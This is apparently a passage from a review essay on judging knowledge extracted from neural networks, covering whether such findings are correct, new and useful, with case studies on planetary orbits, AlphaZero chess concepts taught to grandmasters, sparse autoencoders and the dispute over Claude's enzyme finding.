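Lemos and colleagues' success depended on two of Newton's laws of motion that they had built into the network. It had to calculate acceleration as force divided by mass (the second law), and the forces between two bodies had to be equal and opposite (the third). They acknowledge that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. They also knew the right formula in advance, whereas someone looking for an unknown law would have to test each candidate on new observations.

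In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave their network no such help. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions (R² > 0.9999). The researchers then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics or only how to continue an orbit.

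In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues further trained copies of the network on small data sets whose answers depended only on these quantities. If the network had learned mechanics, it should have used them to generalise from a few examples. Instead, it often gave different answers for solar systems in very similar states, and similar answers for systems in very different states.

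The researchers also trained the network to output the strength of gravity, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they applied symbolic regression to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

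Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb for different data instead of one general law. The extracted formulas are false as laws of gravity, but they may also describe the network poorly. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if no short formula fits the network's outputs, the best available one may look arbitrary. The results do show that the network predicted orbits accurately without having learned a general law of force.

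They found a similar gap with networks trained on records of the board game Othello. When a network had to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal next moves. The network had needed to learn only part of the board's state to predict legal moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were next to each other. It learned this imperfectly. A linear probe on its representations of these words recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. The law of gravitation requires distances, which are difficult to calculate from such imprecise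 representations.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions the networks could use. They then used linear probes to look for two descriptions of an orbit. Newton's description uses the force on the planet, while Johannes Kepler's earlier one uses the shape of the planet's elliptical path.

| Past positions available | R² of probes for the force | R² of probes for the ellipse |
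|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with a long memory seem to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it. They also predicted the planets' positions more accurately than the networks with a short memory, so someone who chose the network with the best predictions would have extracted Kepler's description.

These probes show only that the information could be read from the network, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could search for forces and ellipses only because they already knew about both. To predict the next position, the network given the last two positions has to work out how the planet's velocity is changing, which amounts to calculating the force. The experiment can't show whether such a network would learn how gravity depends on mass, which was part of the test by Vafa and colleagues, because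 all the simulated planets orbited the same sun and the force per unit of mass therefore depended only on position.

Kepler's description is true of these orbits. An ellipse formula extracted from the network with the long memory would pass a test on held-out planets and on planets someone else simulated with the same sun. But if something knocked a planet off course, the old ellipse would give the wrong path, while Newton's law would still give the right one.

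## How can one tell whether extracted knowledge is new?

If researchers extract Kepler's elliptical orbits or Newton's law of gravitation from a network, the result is correct but not new, because both have been in textbooks for centuries. In most cases it is harder to tell whether a finding is new, and researchers have compared their findings with several bodies of earlier knowledge.

| Compared with | The finding counts as new if | Main weakness |
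|---|---|---|
| Another extraction method | The other method misses it | This reveals nothing about what people know |
| A database | No entry matches it | Databases have gaps |
| Published literature | A search turns up no earlier report | The search misses unpublished work and reports that use other terms |
| Expert opinion | Specialists don't recognise it | A few specialists can't know everything in their field |
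| Human behaviour | It doesn't appear in records of what people do | People may know things they rarely do |

The same feature can count as new or familiar depending on what it is compared with. In his atlas of two single-cell networks, Kendiukhov called 99.8% of the SAE features novel, meaning that a standard linear decomposition of the activations misses them. A feature for cell division could be novel in this sense. But many of the features also matched a group of genes in a database, so they were already familiar to biologists.

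Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease is a less extreme case. The length of DNA fragments in blood was already an established signal of cancer when Goodfire proposed it as a signal of Alzheimer's. A cancer researcher would have recognised the measurement, so only its link to Alzheimer's, if real, is new.

### Why a missing database entry proves little

A feature without a match in a database may represent something unknown to science, something known that the database omits, or nothing at all. Suppose a method produces 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true and known, 50 are true and new, and 250 are false, and no false claim matches a database entry. A database that lists all the known truths leaves 300 claims unmatched, while one that lists 80% of them leaves 440 unmatched. In both cases, only 50 of the unmatched claims are true and new.

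| Claims | True and known | True and new | False | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 50 | 250 | 25% |
| No match in the 80% database | 140 | 50 | 250 | 57% |
| No match in the complete database | 0 | 50 | 250 | 83% |

Selecting the unmatched claims more than doubles the share of false ones. A better database raises that share further, because it removes more true claims and leaves all the errors. A match with earlier knowledge makes a claim more believable but also shows that it isn't new. Unmatched claims lack this evidence, which is the easiest to get, so someone who ranks extracted claims by novelty needs another way to check them, such as an experiment.

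Chess avoids part of this problem, because strong programs can evaluate a move that no person has ever considered. Partly for this reason, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) chose chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, where they searched a machine for ideas that people lack.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a search procedure with a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning in each position. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and records how often it visited each one and an estimate of how good it is.

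Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another because of some concept, and that a direction in the network's activations represents this concept. They looked for the direction in three steps:

1. Take the line that AlphaZero chose from a position, along with lines that the search rated lower or visited less.
2. Run the positions in these lines through the network and save the activations at one layer.
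3. Find the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every move. Here z⁺ stands for activations from the chosen line, z⁻ for those from a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

A vector of zeros would also meet this condition, so the search needs a rule to exclude it. Suppose the rule is that the two sides must differ by at least 1, and that the layer has only two units. After one move, the activations are (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2) in the rejected one. After the next move, they are (4, 3) and (2, 2). The first unit is higher by 2 in the chosen line both times, while the second is lower once and higher once. The smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0), which gives no weight to the inconsistent unit.

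AlphaZero may also choose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, and for those cases Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality. They left out pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. They also used rejected lines that branched off at several different moves, so that fewer vectors would fit by accident. A vector could still fit without representing any specific idea. For example, a vector for "this position is favourable" would tend to have higher values in the lines AlphaZero chose, whatever made them good.

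The method worked well on concepts that people had already labelled. At layer 19 of the network, vectors for the presence of particular pieces met the condition in 99% of held-out cases, compared with 92% for strategic themes from a puzzle collection and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish.

To find out whether such vectors influence AlphaZero's moves, Schut and colleagues amplified them:

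z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

This version of amplification also shrinks the original activations. With α = 0.1 and the best value of β, 0.01, the formula shrinks them by 10% and adds a vector with a thousandth of their original length.

The test used 100 puzzles for each strategic theme and counted those where the network's preferred move was an accepted solution. Improvement was relative, so a rise from 60 to 66 would count as 10%. Amplifying a theme's vector could improve play on that theme's puzzles, and vectors that had done better on held-out positions gave larger improvements. The shrinking alone can't easily explain that difference, because the shrinking is the same for every vector. The experiment is evidence that the method can find directions that AlphaZero uses, but it is only indirect evidence about concepts without a human name, because people had already named all of these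 themes.

### Scoring the novelty of a direction

Schut and colleagues tried to find new concepts in two ways. First, they searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, but people may already know those ideas, so the researchers also compared AlphaZero's games with human ones.

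They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top-level human games through the network, and calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe the set exactly. For example, (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) have rank 1 because they point in the same direction, and adding (0, 1) raises the rank to 2. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, out of a possible 16,384. The input positions were about equally varied, with ranks of 728 and 730.

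Schut and colleagues took the 5% difference at layer 19 as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games. It is only a hint because a sample's rank can grow with its size, so another few thousand human positions might add some of the missing directions.

The novelty score applies to a single concept vector v. It measures how well v can be rebuilt from directions that are prominent in human games, compared with directions that are prominent in AlphaZero's games:

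novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The vectors uʰ and uᵃ are the k most prominent directions in the activations from human games and AlphaZero's games, respectively. Each vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the others in its set. The numbers β and γ are chosen to minimize each error. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do.

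Suppose the activation space has two dimensions and k is 1. The main direction is (1, 0) in human games and (0.6, 0.8) in AlphaZero's games. For the concept (0, 1), the closest multiple of (1, 0) is (0, 0), so the error for human games is 1. The closest multiple of (0.6, 0.8) is (0.48, 0.64), so the error for AlphaZero's games is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. The table adds two more concepts.

| Concept vector | Error with human games | Error with AlphaZero's games | Novelty score |
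|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The last concept gets a positive score even though it points mostly along the human direction. The score also depends on k. With k = 2, each set of directions would cover the whole plane, so all the errors would be 0 and nothing would count as new. Schut and colleagues accepted a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error at every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed an earlier test of whether another network could learn them.

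Nearly three-quarters of the concepts therefore passed. However, the vectors came from lines of play that AlphaZero preferred, so its own games might describe them better for reasons unrelated to human knowledge. A useful control would be to extract vectors in the same way from positions in human games and count how many also pass.

### Rare in games or unknown to players?

If a direction is rare in human games, players may never have had the idea, or they may know it but seldom get to use it. A comparison based on games can't distinguish the two. Schut and colleagues describe one position where AlphaZero provokes a pawn move with its bishop, which allows a queen sacrifice a few moves later for a lasting advantage. They note that provoking weaknesses with a bishop is a familiar idea. Every strong player knows about queen sacrifices too, but they are rare because they seldom work.

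The score can also miss ideas that are new. If human games cover two directions, any mixture of them has an error of zero, even if no player has ever combined the two ideas. This limitation is serious because Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in how much weight it gives each concept in a position. For instance, it may leave its king in the centre to gain space, where a human player would follow the usual advice and bring the king to safety.

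Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network. When the network processes a human game, it may represent a possibility that both players overlooked. The score then counts this possibility as part of human play.

Experts can provide a separate check. Grandmasters who studied some of the positions called certain moves "something new" and "not natural", although one of them had found AlphaZero's move in a position before seeing AlphaZero's analysis. Schut and colleagues also measured how the new concepts related to labelled ones. The concept behind the queen sacrifice was strongly linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Measuring these links is more informative than just calling a concept new, because it indicates which parts of the idea a player would already recognise.

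### Testing whether a method could find something new

Researchers can't directly measure how much undiscovered knowledge a method finds, but they can run a rediscovery test, in which they withhold concepts people already know from the method and check whether it finds them. This resembles a test with planted knowledge but is more realistic, because the network learned the concepts in ordinary training.

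In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on DINOv3, a network that processes images. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on its activations for one collection of photographs, without labels. They then checked whether each kind of object had a matching feature, using a different collection in which people had outlined and named the objects.

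Here, DINOv3 divides each image into 256 patches. A good "person" feature should respond more strongly to patches that show a person than to all others. Average precision measures how well a feature does this, with 1 being perfect. Beattie and colleagues counted a kind of object as covered if at least one feature reached 0.3. Purity is the fraction of a feature's 16 most strongly activating patches that show the object. The table compares the SAE with three older methods: k-means, which sorts patches into clusters; principal component analysis (PCA); and SemiNMF, which describes each patch as a combination of parts.

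| Method | Kinds of object covered | Mean average precision | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 2.6% | 0.031 | 0.795 |
| PCA | 7.9% | 0.093 | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 7.9% | 0.088 | 0.696 |
| SAE | 26.4% | 0.224 | 0.748 |

The SAE covered over three times as many kinds of object as any of the older methods. Part of its lead over PCA may come from its larger dictionary, since PCA's 256 directions gave it fewer chances of a match. But k-means had 16,384 clusters and the worst coverage, so size can't be the whole explanation. Ranking the methods by purity would have put a different one first. A cluster's top patches can nearly all show the same object even if the cluster misses most of the patches that show it.

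Even the SAE missed about three-quarters of the objects, although these were ordinary things people had already named. A variant that trains several nested dictionaries at once raised coverage to 40.5%. When a method misses this much of what is known, its failure to find something unknown is weak evidence that it isn't there.

Beattie and colleagues then moved to ecology. An SAE found features for parts of fish anatomy without anatomical labels. In another test, they wanted to know which features distinguish subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies that mimic one another. They ranked the features by selectivity:

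selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

The AUROC here measures how well a feature ranks butterflies of one subspecies above those of the other. A feature with an AUROC of 0.9 has the same selectivity, 0.8, as one with an AUROC of 0.1, because both separate the subspecies equally well. Ranking the features by selectivity required only the names of the subspecies, and traits that biologists already use to tell the butterflies apart were near the top.

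A feature near the top that matches no known trait could be a wing marking nobody has described, or a difference in how people photographed the two subspecies. A successful rediscovery test is a reason to look at such a feature, but it doesn't show how often unfamiliar features are real. Beattie and colleagues describe their tests as preparation for discovery and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

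A rediscovery test also fails if the withheld concept reaches the results by another route. The butterfly SAE had no access to descriptions of diagnostic traits. But if a language model had labelled the features, it could have supplied the traits from biology texts in its training data, as the verbalizers did with facts about countries and people.

### Measuring new hypotheses

SAEs can also suggest explanations for patterns in large collections of text. Peng and colleagues describe a method for finding what predicts an outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline. An SAE breaks the headlines into features, a selection step keeps the features that predict clicks, and a language model describes each one in words. This produces hypotheses such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

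The cited evaluation measured how many hypotheses were statistically significant and how helpful people rated them. The SAE method scored higher on both than alternatives such as asking a language model directly for hypotheses. Neither measure captures novelty. Researchers had already studied how negative wording affects engagement with headlines, so a hypothesis about negative wording could be significant and helpful without being new.

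One way to measure novelty would be to ask specialists for their predictions before they see the results. Suppose the method produces 20 hypotheses, 12 hold up on new headlines, and the specialists had predicted nine of those 12. The method has then contributed three supported hypotheses that this group did not predict. A different group might have predicted one of the three, so researchers should report the specialists' field and experience with the result.

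These hypotheses are easier to verify than most new claims. Once a feature has a description in words, people or a language model can mark which headlines fit it, and the researcher can test whether fitting the description correlates with clicks without using the SAE. An unreliable feature can therefore still lead to a sound result. This test can't show whether the wording causes the clicks.

Peng and colleagues also warn against judging discovery methods by how well they handle known concepts. In a study with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the language model's own activations. But those tasks specified the concept in advance. Rediscovery tests are closer to real discovery because the method has to produce the concept itself.

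### The dispute over an enzyme system

Even an accurate literature search can't show where a finding came from. This became a public dispute in September 2026, after Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that agents running on its language model Claude had made a discovery in biology. The agents searched DNA databases, so nobody extracted the finding from Claude's activations. It still raises the same question as a verbalizer's output, because a language model may repeat what it learned from someone's work.

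*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what it does.

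The enzyme was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* that described such an enzyme in a large virus, along with the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic claimed novelty for the repeats, their connection with a neighbouring gene, and the idea that all three parts belong to one system.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, then objected that his unpublished research described the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the original New York Times report, adds that he first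 saw the enzymes in 2022 and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

Anthropic and Mestre could both be right about novelty, because the system may have been new to the published literature but already known to a group in Copenhagen. Their disagreement about the source is harder to settle. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He says information about his research could have reached the model through training, but he finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than their announcement suggested. The two groups may also have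 found the system independently.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report from Anthropic by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence about the source of Claude's finding. Session records show that Claude found the system by reading the DNA directly, which the report attributes to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. This supports the claim that Claude noticed the repeats for itself. It is weaker evidence about why Claude considered them important, because those signals could respond in the same way whether or not Mestre's drafts were in the training data.

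A more direct test would be to search the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts. Another would be to repeat the enzyme search with a version of Claude that predates the uploads. If that version also found the system, the leak would not be needed to explain the discovery. A failure would show little, because Mestre had used Anthropic's models for three years, and a version that predates all his uploads would be far less capable. To assess the human contribution, outsiders would need the full instructions and a record of the choices people made, including the decision to search this family of enzymes.

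The source of the finding also affects how much to trust it. If two groups independently notice the same pattern, each result gives the other some support, but a model that repeats one group's drafts adds none. Even if Claude worked independently, a flaw in the data could have misled both Claude and Mestre's group. Mestre says his group had found the system's RNA molecules in data from the same 2022 experiment that Claude used.

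## Does extracted knowledge help people or other systems?

A finding can be true and new without helping anyone. To measure usefulness, researchers have to choose an alternative as well as a task:

usefulness = performance with the extracted knowledge − performance with the alternative

Whether extracted knowledge helps can depend on what it is compared with. In an invented example, nurses sort pneumonia patients into high and low risk. They get 80% right by their own judgement, 84% with a rule extracted from a network, and 86% with the hospital's existing checklist. The rule is 4 percentage points better than the nurses' own judgement but 2 points worse than the checklist. A paper that reported only the 4-point gain would be accurate, but a hospital that replaced its checklist with the rule would sort fewer patients correctly.

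Whether extracted knowledge helps also depends on the task. Nurses who do better with the rule in front of them may do no better without it. That is fine if they will always have it, but a nursing school wants students who still do better next month, without help. The user can also be another system, such as Goodfire's simple classifier for Alzheimer's disease, which used the finding about fragment length without any doctor having to understand it.

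### Convincing explanations

Researchers often evaluate an explanation by asking people how satisfied they are with it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested whether satisfaction indicates that people have learned anything from the explanation. They recruited online workers who knew the rules of chess and taught them two tactics, the fork (one piece attacks two others at once) and the pin (a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it).

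Each person tried up to ten practice puzzles, and a program recommended the best move after a mistake. One group received only the move. A second group also received a "placebic" explanation, which sounds like a reason but contains no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third received an "actionable" explanation that named the tactic and the pieces involved. Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help. The score rewarded speed and few mistakes:

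score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Someone who solved a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds would score 1/√60 = 0.129.

| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The group with empty explanations did best during practice but worst in the test, where the actionable group beat it by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.02). In a survey afterwards, the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how well they thought the program had explained its moves. The survey alone would therefore not have shown which explanations taught people something.

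The study by Shymanski and colleagues leaves it unclear whether the explanations taught more than the recommended moves did, because the actionable group's lead over the group with no explanations was not significant. With only about 30 survey answers per group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. The researchers discarded 44% of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, but they kept almost the same share in each group, which makes it less likely that the filter produced the difference. The remaining 208 attempts came from only 70 people, so they are not independent. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment is about how to evaluate explanations and doesn't show whether those extracted from a network would help.

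### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Concept detection, such as deciding whether a tweet is happy, is a common task for a program. A classifier could do this from SAE features, but the obvious alternative is a plain probe on the network's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), the 113-task study mentioned in the previous section, compared the two. According to Peng and colleagues, one classifier received the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, at the last token of each text, and another received the SAE features computed from the same activations.

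The SAE classifier did no better overall, and it had no advantage when there were few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

The result with few examples counts against SAEs more than the other results do. An SAE's features are computed from the activations, so they can't contain information the activations lack, and the SAE's reconstruction errors show that it loses some. A plain probe should therefore be hard to beat with plenty of clean data. But with only ten labelled tweets, training a probe means choosing one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the SAE already had a feature for happiness, training the classifier would only require finding that feature and setting a threshold. This could have made an SAE worth using, but the tests didn't show such a benefit.

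Wu and colleagues, also in 2025, tested 500 concepts on a smaller Gemma model. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did, including a plain probe and asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. The researchers also tried to make the model include a concept in its replies, such as the Golden Gate Bridge when someone asked where to go that day. A language model judged whether each reply was fluent and relevant and included the concept. Amplifying an SAE feature worked less well than asking for the concept in the prompt or training the model on suitable replies. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on SAEs a lower priority.

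Peng and colleagues reply that such tasks name the concept in advance, whereas discovery starts without a concept to train a probe on. They also point out that newer studies of known concepts are more favourable to SAEs, especially where cost matters.

The reply explains why a plain probe is the wrong baseline for discovery. To show that SAEs are useful for discovery, researchers have to compare them with another method that produces candidates, such as a language model that reads some headlines and proposes hypotheses. The evaluation of headline hypotheses in the previous section made this kind of comparison, and the SAE method did better.

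A complete comparison would also count the work each method takes. Suppose 12 of 20 hypotheses from an SAE hold up on new data, compared with 9 of 20 from a language model, but the SAE takes three days to set up and the language model takes an hour. A researcher with one week might prefer the language model, while one who needs the three extra findings might still choose the SAE. That researcher could then train a plain probe to detect each concept the SAE found, so one project could use both results about SAEs.

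### Teaching a concept to another network

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their chess study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and count something as knowledge only if it helps to solve a task. Before they showed any concept to a person, they tested whether it could help another network, a property they call teachability.

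Once they had a vector for a concept, the test had five steps:

1. Collect example positions, called prototypes. In each one, AlphaZero's chosen line of play fits the vector better than a rejected line at every move. Divide these at random into training and test positions.
2. Choose a student that understands chess but probably lacks the concept. The students were versions of AlphaZero saved earlier in its training. Schut and colleagues took the latest version that preferred the same move as the teacher, the later AlphaZero network, in less than 20% of the test positions.
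3. Train the student to copy the teacher's move probabilities in the training positions.
4. Measure how often the student and the teacher prefer the same move in the test positions, which the student has not seen.
5. Train another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and compare the two.

In step 3, training reduces the following loss, added up over all the training positions:

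loss = Σ t × ln(t / s)

Here t and s are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a move, and the sum runs over the legal moves. Suppose there are only two legal moves, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A student that gives 0.5 to each has a loss of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04.

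Step 5 is necessary because the teacher is much stronger than the student, so the student would learn something from almost any set of the teacher's moves. In one set of results, a student from early in training (16,000 steps) learned more from the prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student played the test positions as well as versions of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

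The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may just be better teaching material in general, perhaps because they come from positions where the choice of plan matters more. The table uses invented figures to show how to separate this general benefit from the effect of the concept.

| Training positions | Agreement on the concept's test positions | Agreement on random positions |
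|---|---|---|
| The concept's prototypes | 50% | 35% |
| Random positions | 30% | 25% |

The prototypes give an advantage of 20 points on the concept and 10 points elsewhere. Only the 10-point difference is evidence that the student learned something specific to the concept.

This stage of the selection removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the choice of a student with less than 20% agreement, so it does not show that nearly all of the removed concepts were impossible to teach. A concept could have been removed because no suitable student lacked it, which would make it unsuitable for the test but would not make it useless. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed this stage, and about 17 or 18 also passed the novelty filter described in the previous section.

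The student learns from positions that the vector helped to select, not from the vector itself, so the test measures whether the vector is useful for selecting training examples. The student is also an earlier version of its teacher, with the same design. It may learn easily from examples that would teach a person nothing, since people can't adjust millions of weights to fit a list of move probabilities.

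### Teaching grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried the surviving concepts on people. Their four participants were among the top grandmasters in the world, and all held current or former world championship titles. Each one worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The grandmaster solved puzzles without help.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated.
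3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts, again without help.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words.

| Grandmaster | Correct in phase 1 | Correct in phase 3 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
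| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 22 |

The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 correct out of 16. That score would lower the overall gain only from 22 points to 21.

If every puzzle were an independent trial, the standard error of the gain would be √(0.25 × 0.75/52 + 0.47 × 0.53/51) ≈ 0.092, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 40 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because puzzles answered by the same player are not fully independent. Much of the gain also comes from the first player. The other three improved by 16 points, and the 95% confidence interval for their gain includes zero.

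Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain could still be statistically significant with an error of 0.32, but the evidence would be much weaker.

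Even if the improvement is real, it might have causes other than learning the concepts. The experiment with student networks controlled for general improvement, but the grandmaster study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the players would have improved by studying other AlphaZero positions for the same length of time. After phase 2, they knew that the answers were often quiet, unnatural-looking moves, and could have started looking for such moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level always look for moves that aren't obvious. That makes the explanation less likely, though the low scores in phase 1 show that the players had room to adjust to this kind of puzzle.

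Unequal puzzle difficulty is a smaller problem. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, so neither phase was more likely to get the harder ones. The confidence interval already allows for most of the chance differences in difficulty. However, with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one unusually hard puzzle can make a concept look impossible to learn.

Using AlphaZero's move as the correct answer also makes the score an imperfect measure of skill. A grandmaster gets no credit for a different move that is just as good, and can raise their score by learning to guess AlphaZero's preferences without playing better. AlphaZero's moves are usually good, so closer agreement with them probably reflects some gain in skill, but the size of that gain is unknown.

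The scores also can't show whether the vectors were necessary, because the grandmasters, like the student networks, learned from positions and moves. Strong players already study with chess programs, so studying the prototypes is best compared with spending the same amount of time on positions that a coach or chess program chose in the usual way. Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

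### Learning from AI in ordinary play

Little other evidence exists about teaching people knowledge extracted from a network. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few studies have tried to teach people using the knowledge of superhuman game programs. But many players have learned from such programs informally, by studying their games and using them to analyze particular moves. The results of this informal learning give some idea of what an extraction method has to improve on.

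Professional Go players began training with neural networks after AlphaGo beat a top player in 2016. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured strategic tension, their term for how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another.

To measure tension, they treated groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network. They used KataGo, an open-source Go program, to estimate who would end up controlling each part of the board, then repeatedly placed a stone at random to see which estimates changed together. Points whose estimates changed together got stronger links. Link strength also depended on distance, size and how close a group was to capture. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. If every link has a strength of 1, the tension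 is 1 for two connected points, 2 for three points that are all connected to each other, and 3 for four.

Tension in professional games rose over the period, and after 2016 it came closer to that of a strong Go program. This is consistent with players learning from AI, but the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker. There was also no comparable group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes in training or competition could have contributed.

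Beginners' games have more tension than experts' games, and random moves produce even more, so more tension does not mean better play. Cerioli and colleagues distinguish modern professional games from beginners' games by where players put their stones and how many they capture. They cite earlier studies that linked exposure to AI with better moves and more novelty, but also with convergence on fewer patterns of play. A player who copies an opening from a program may play better moves and still be unable to choose well in an unfamiliar position.

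An experiment in chess clubs provides better evidence about cause and effect. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani gave club members a training program to use at home. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, 216 people took part in 12 weeks of training, and about half were 18 or younger. *Research platform overview*, a page on Poulidis's website, explains that participants played against a chess program set to their own level. Everyone received automatic tips at critical moments, and one group could also ask to see the best move.

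Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning* reports that people who received only automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for moves improved by 30%. Both groups had access to the same program and its knowledge, so the difference came from how they could use it. INSEAD Knowledge's *How demand AI assistance undermines learning* adds that the second group knew they were relying on the program too much but asked for more and more help anyway. Because both groups received tips, the comparison doesn't measure how much they would have learned without AI.

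Players may also use AI badly by asking for feedback at the wrong times. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert analysed data on 52,000 people from an online chess platform. Players were much more likely to ask for AI feedback on their successes than on their failures, yet they did worse after feedback on successes and better after feedback on failures. The players chose when to ask, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

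Given these results, it is risky to judge an extraction method by a single human study. If people learn nothing from a set of concepts, the concepts may be useless, or the lessons may be poor. For example, grandmasters who see AlphaZero's answer immediately might learn less than those who first have to commit to a move, as the grandmasters did in phase 1.

### A design for a better study

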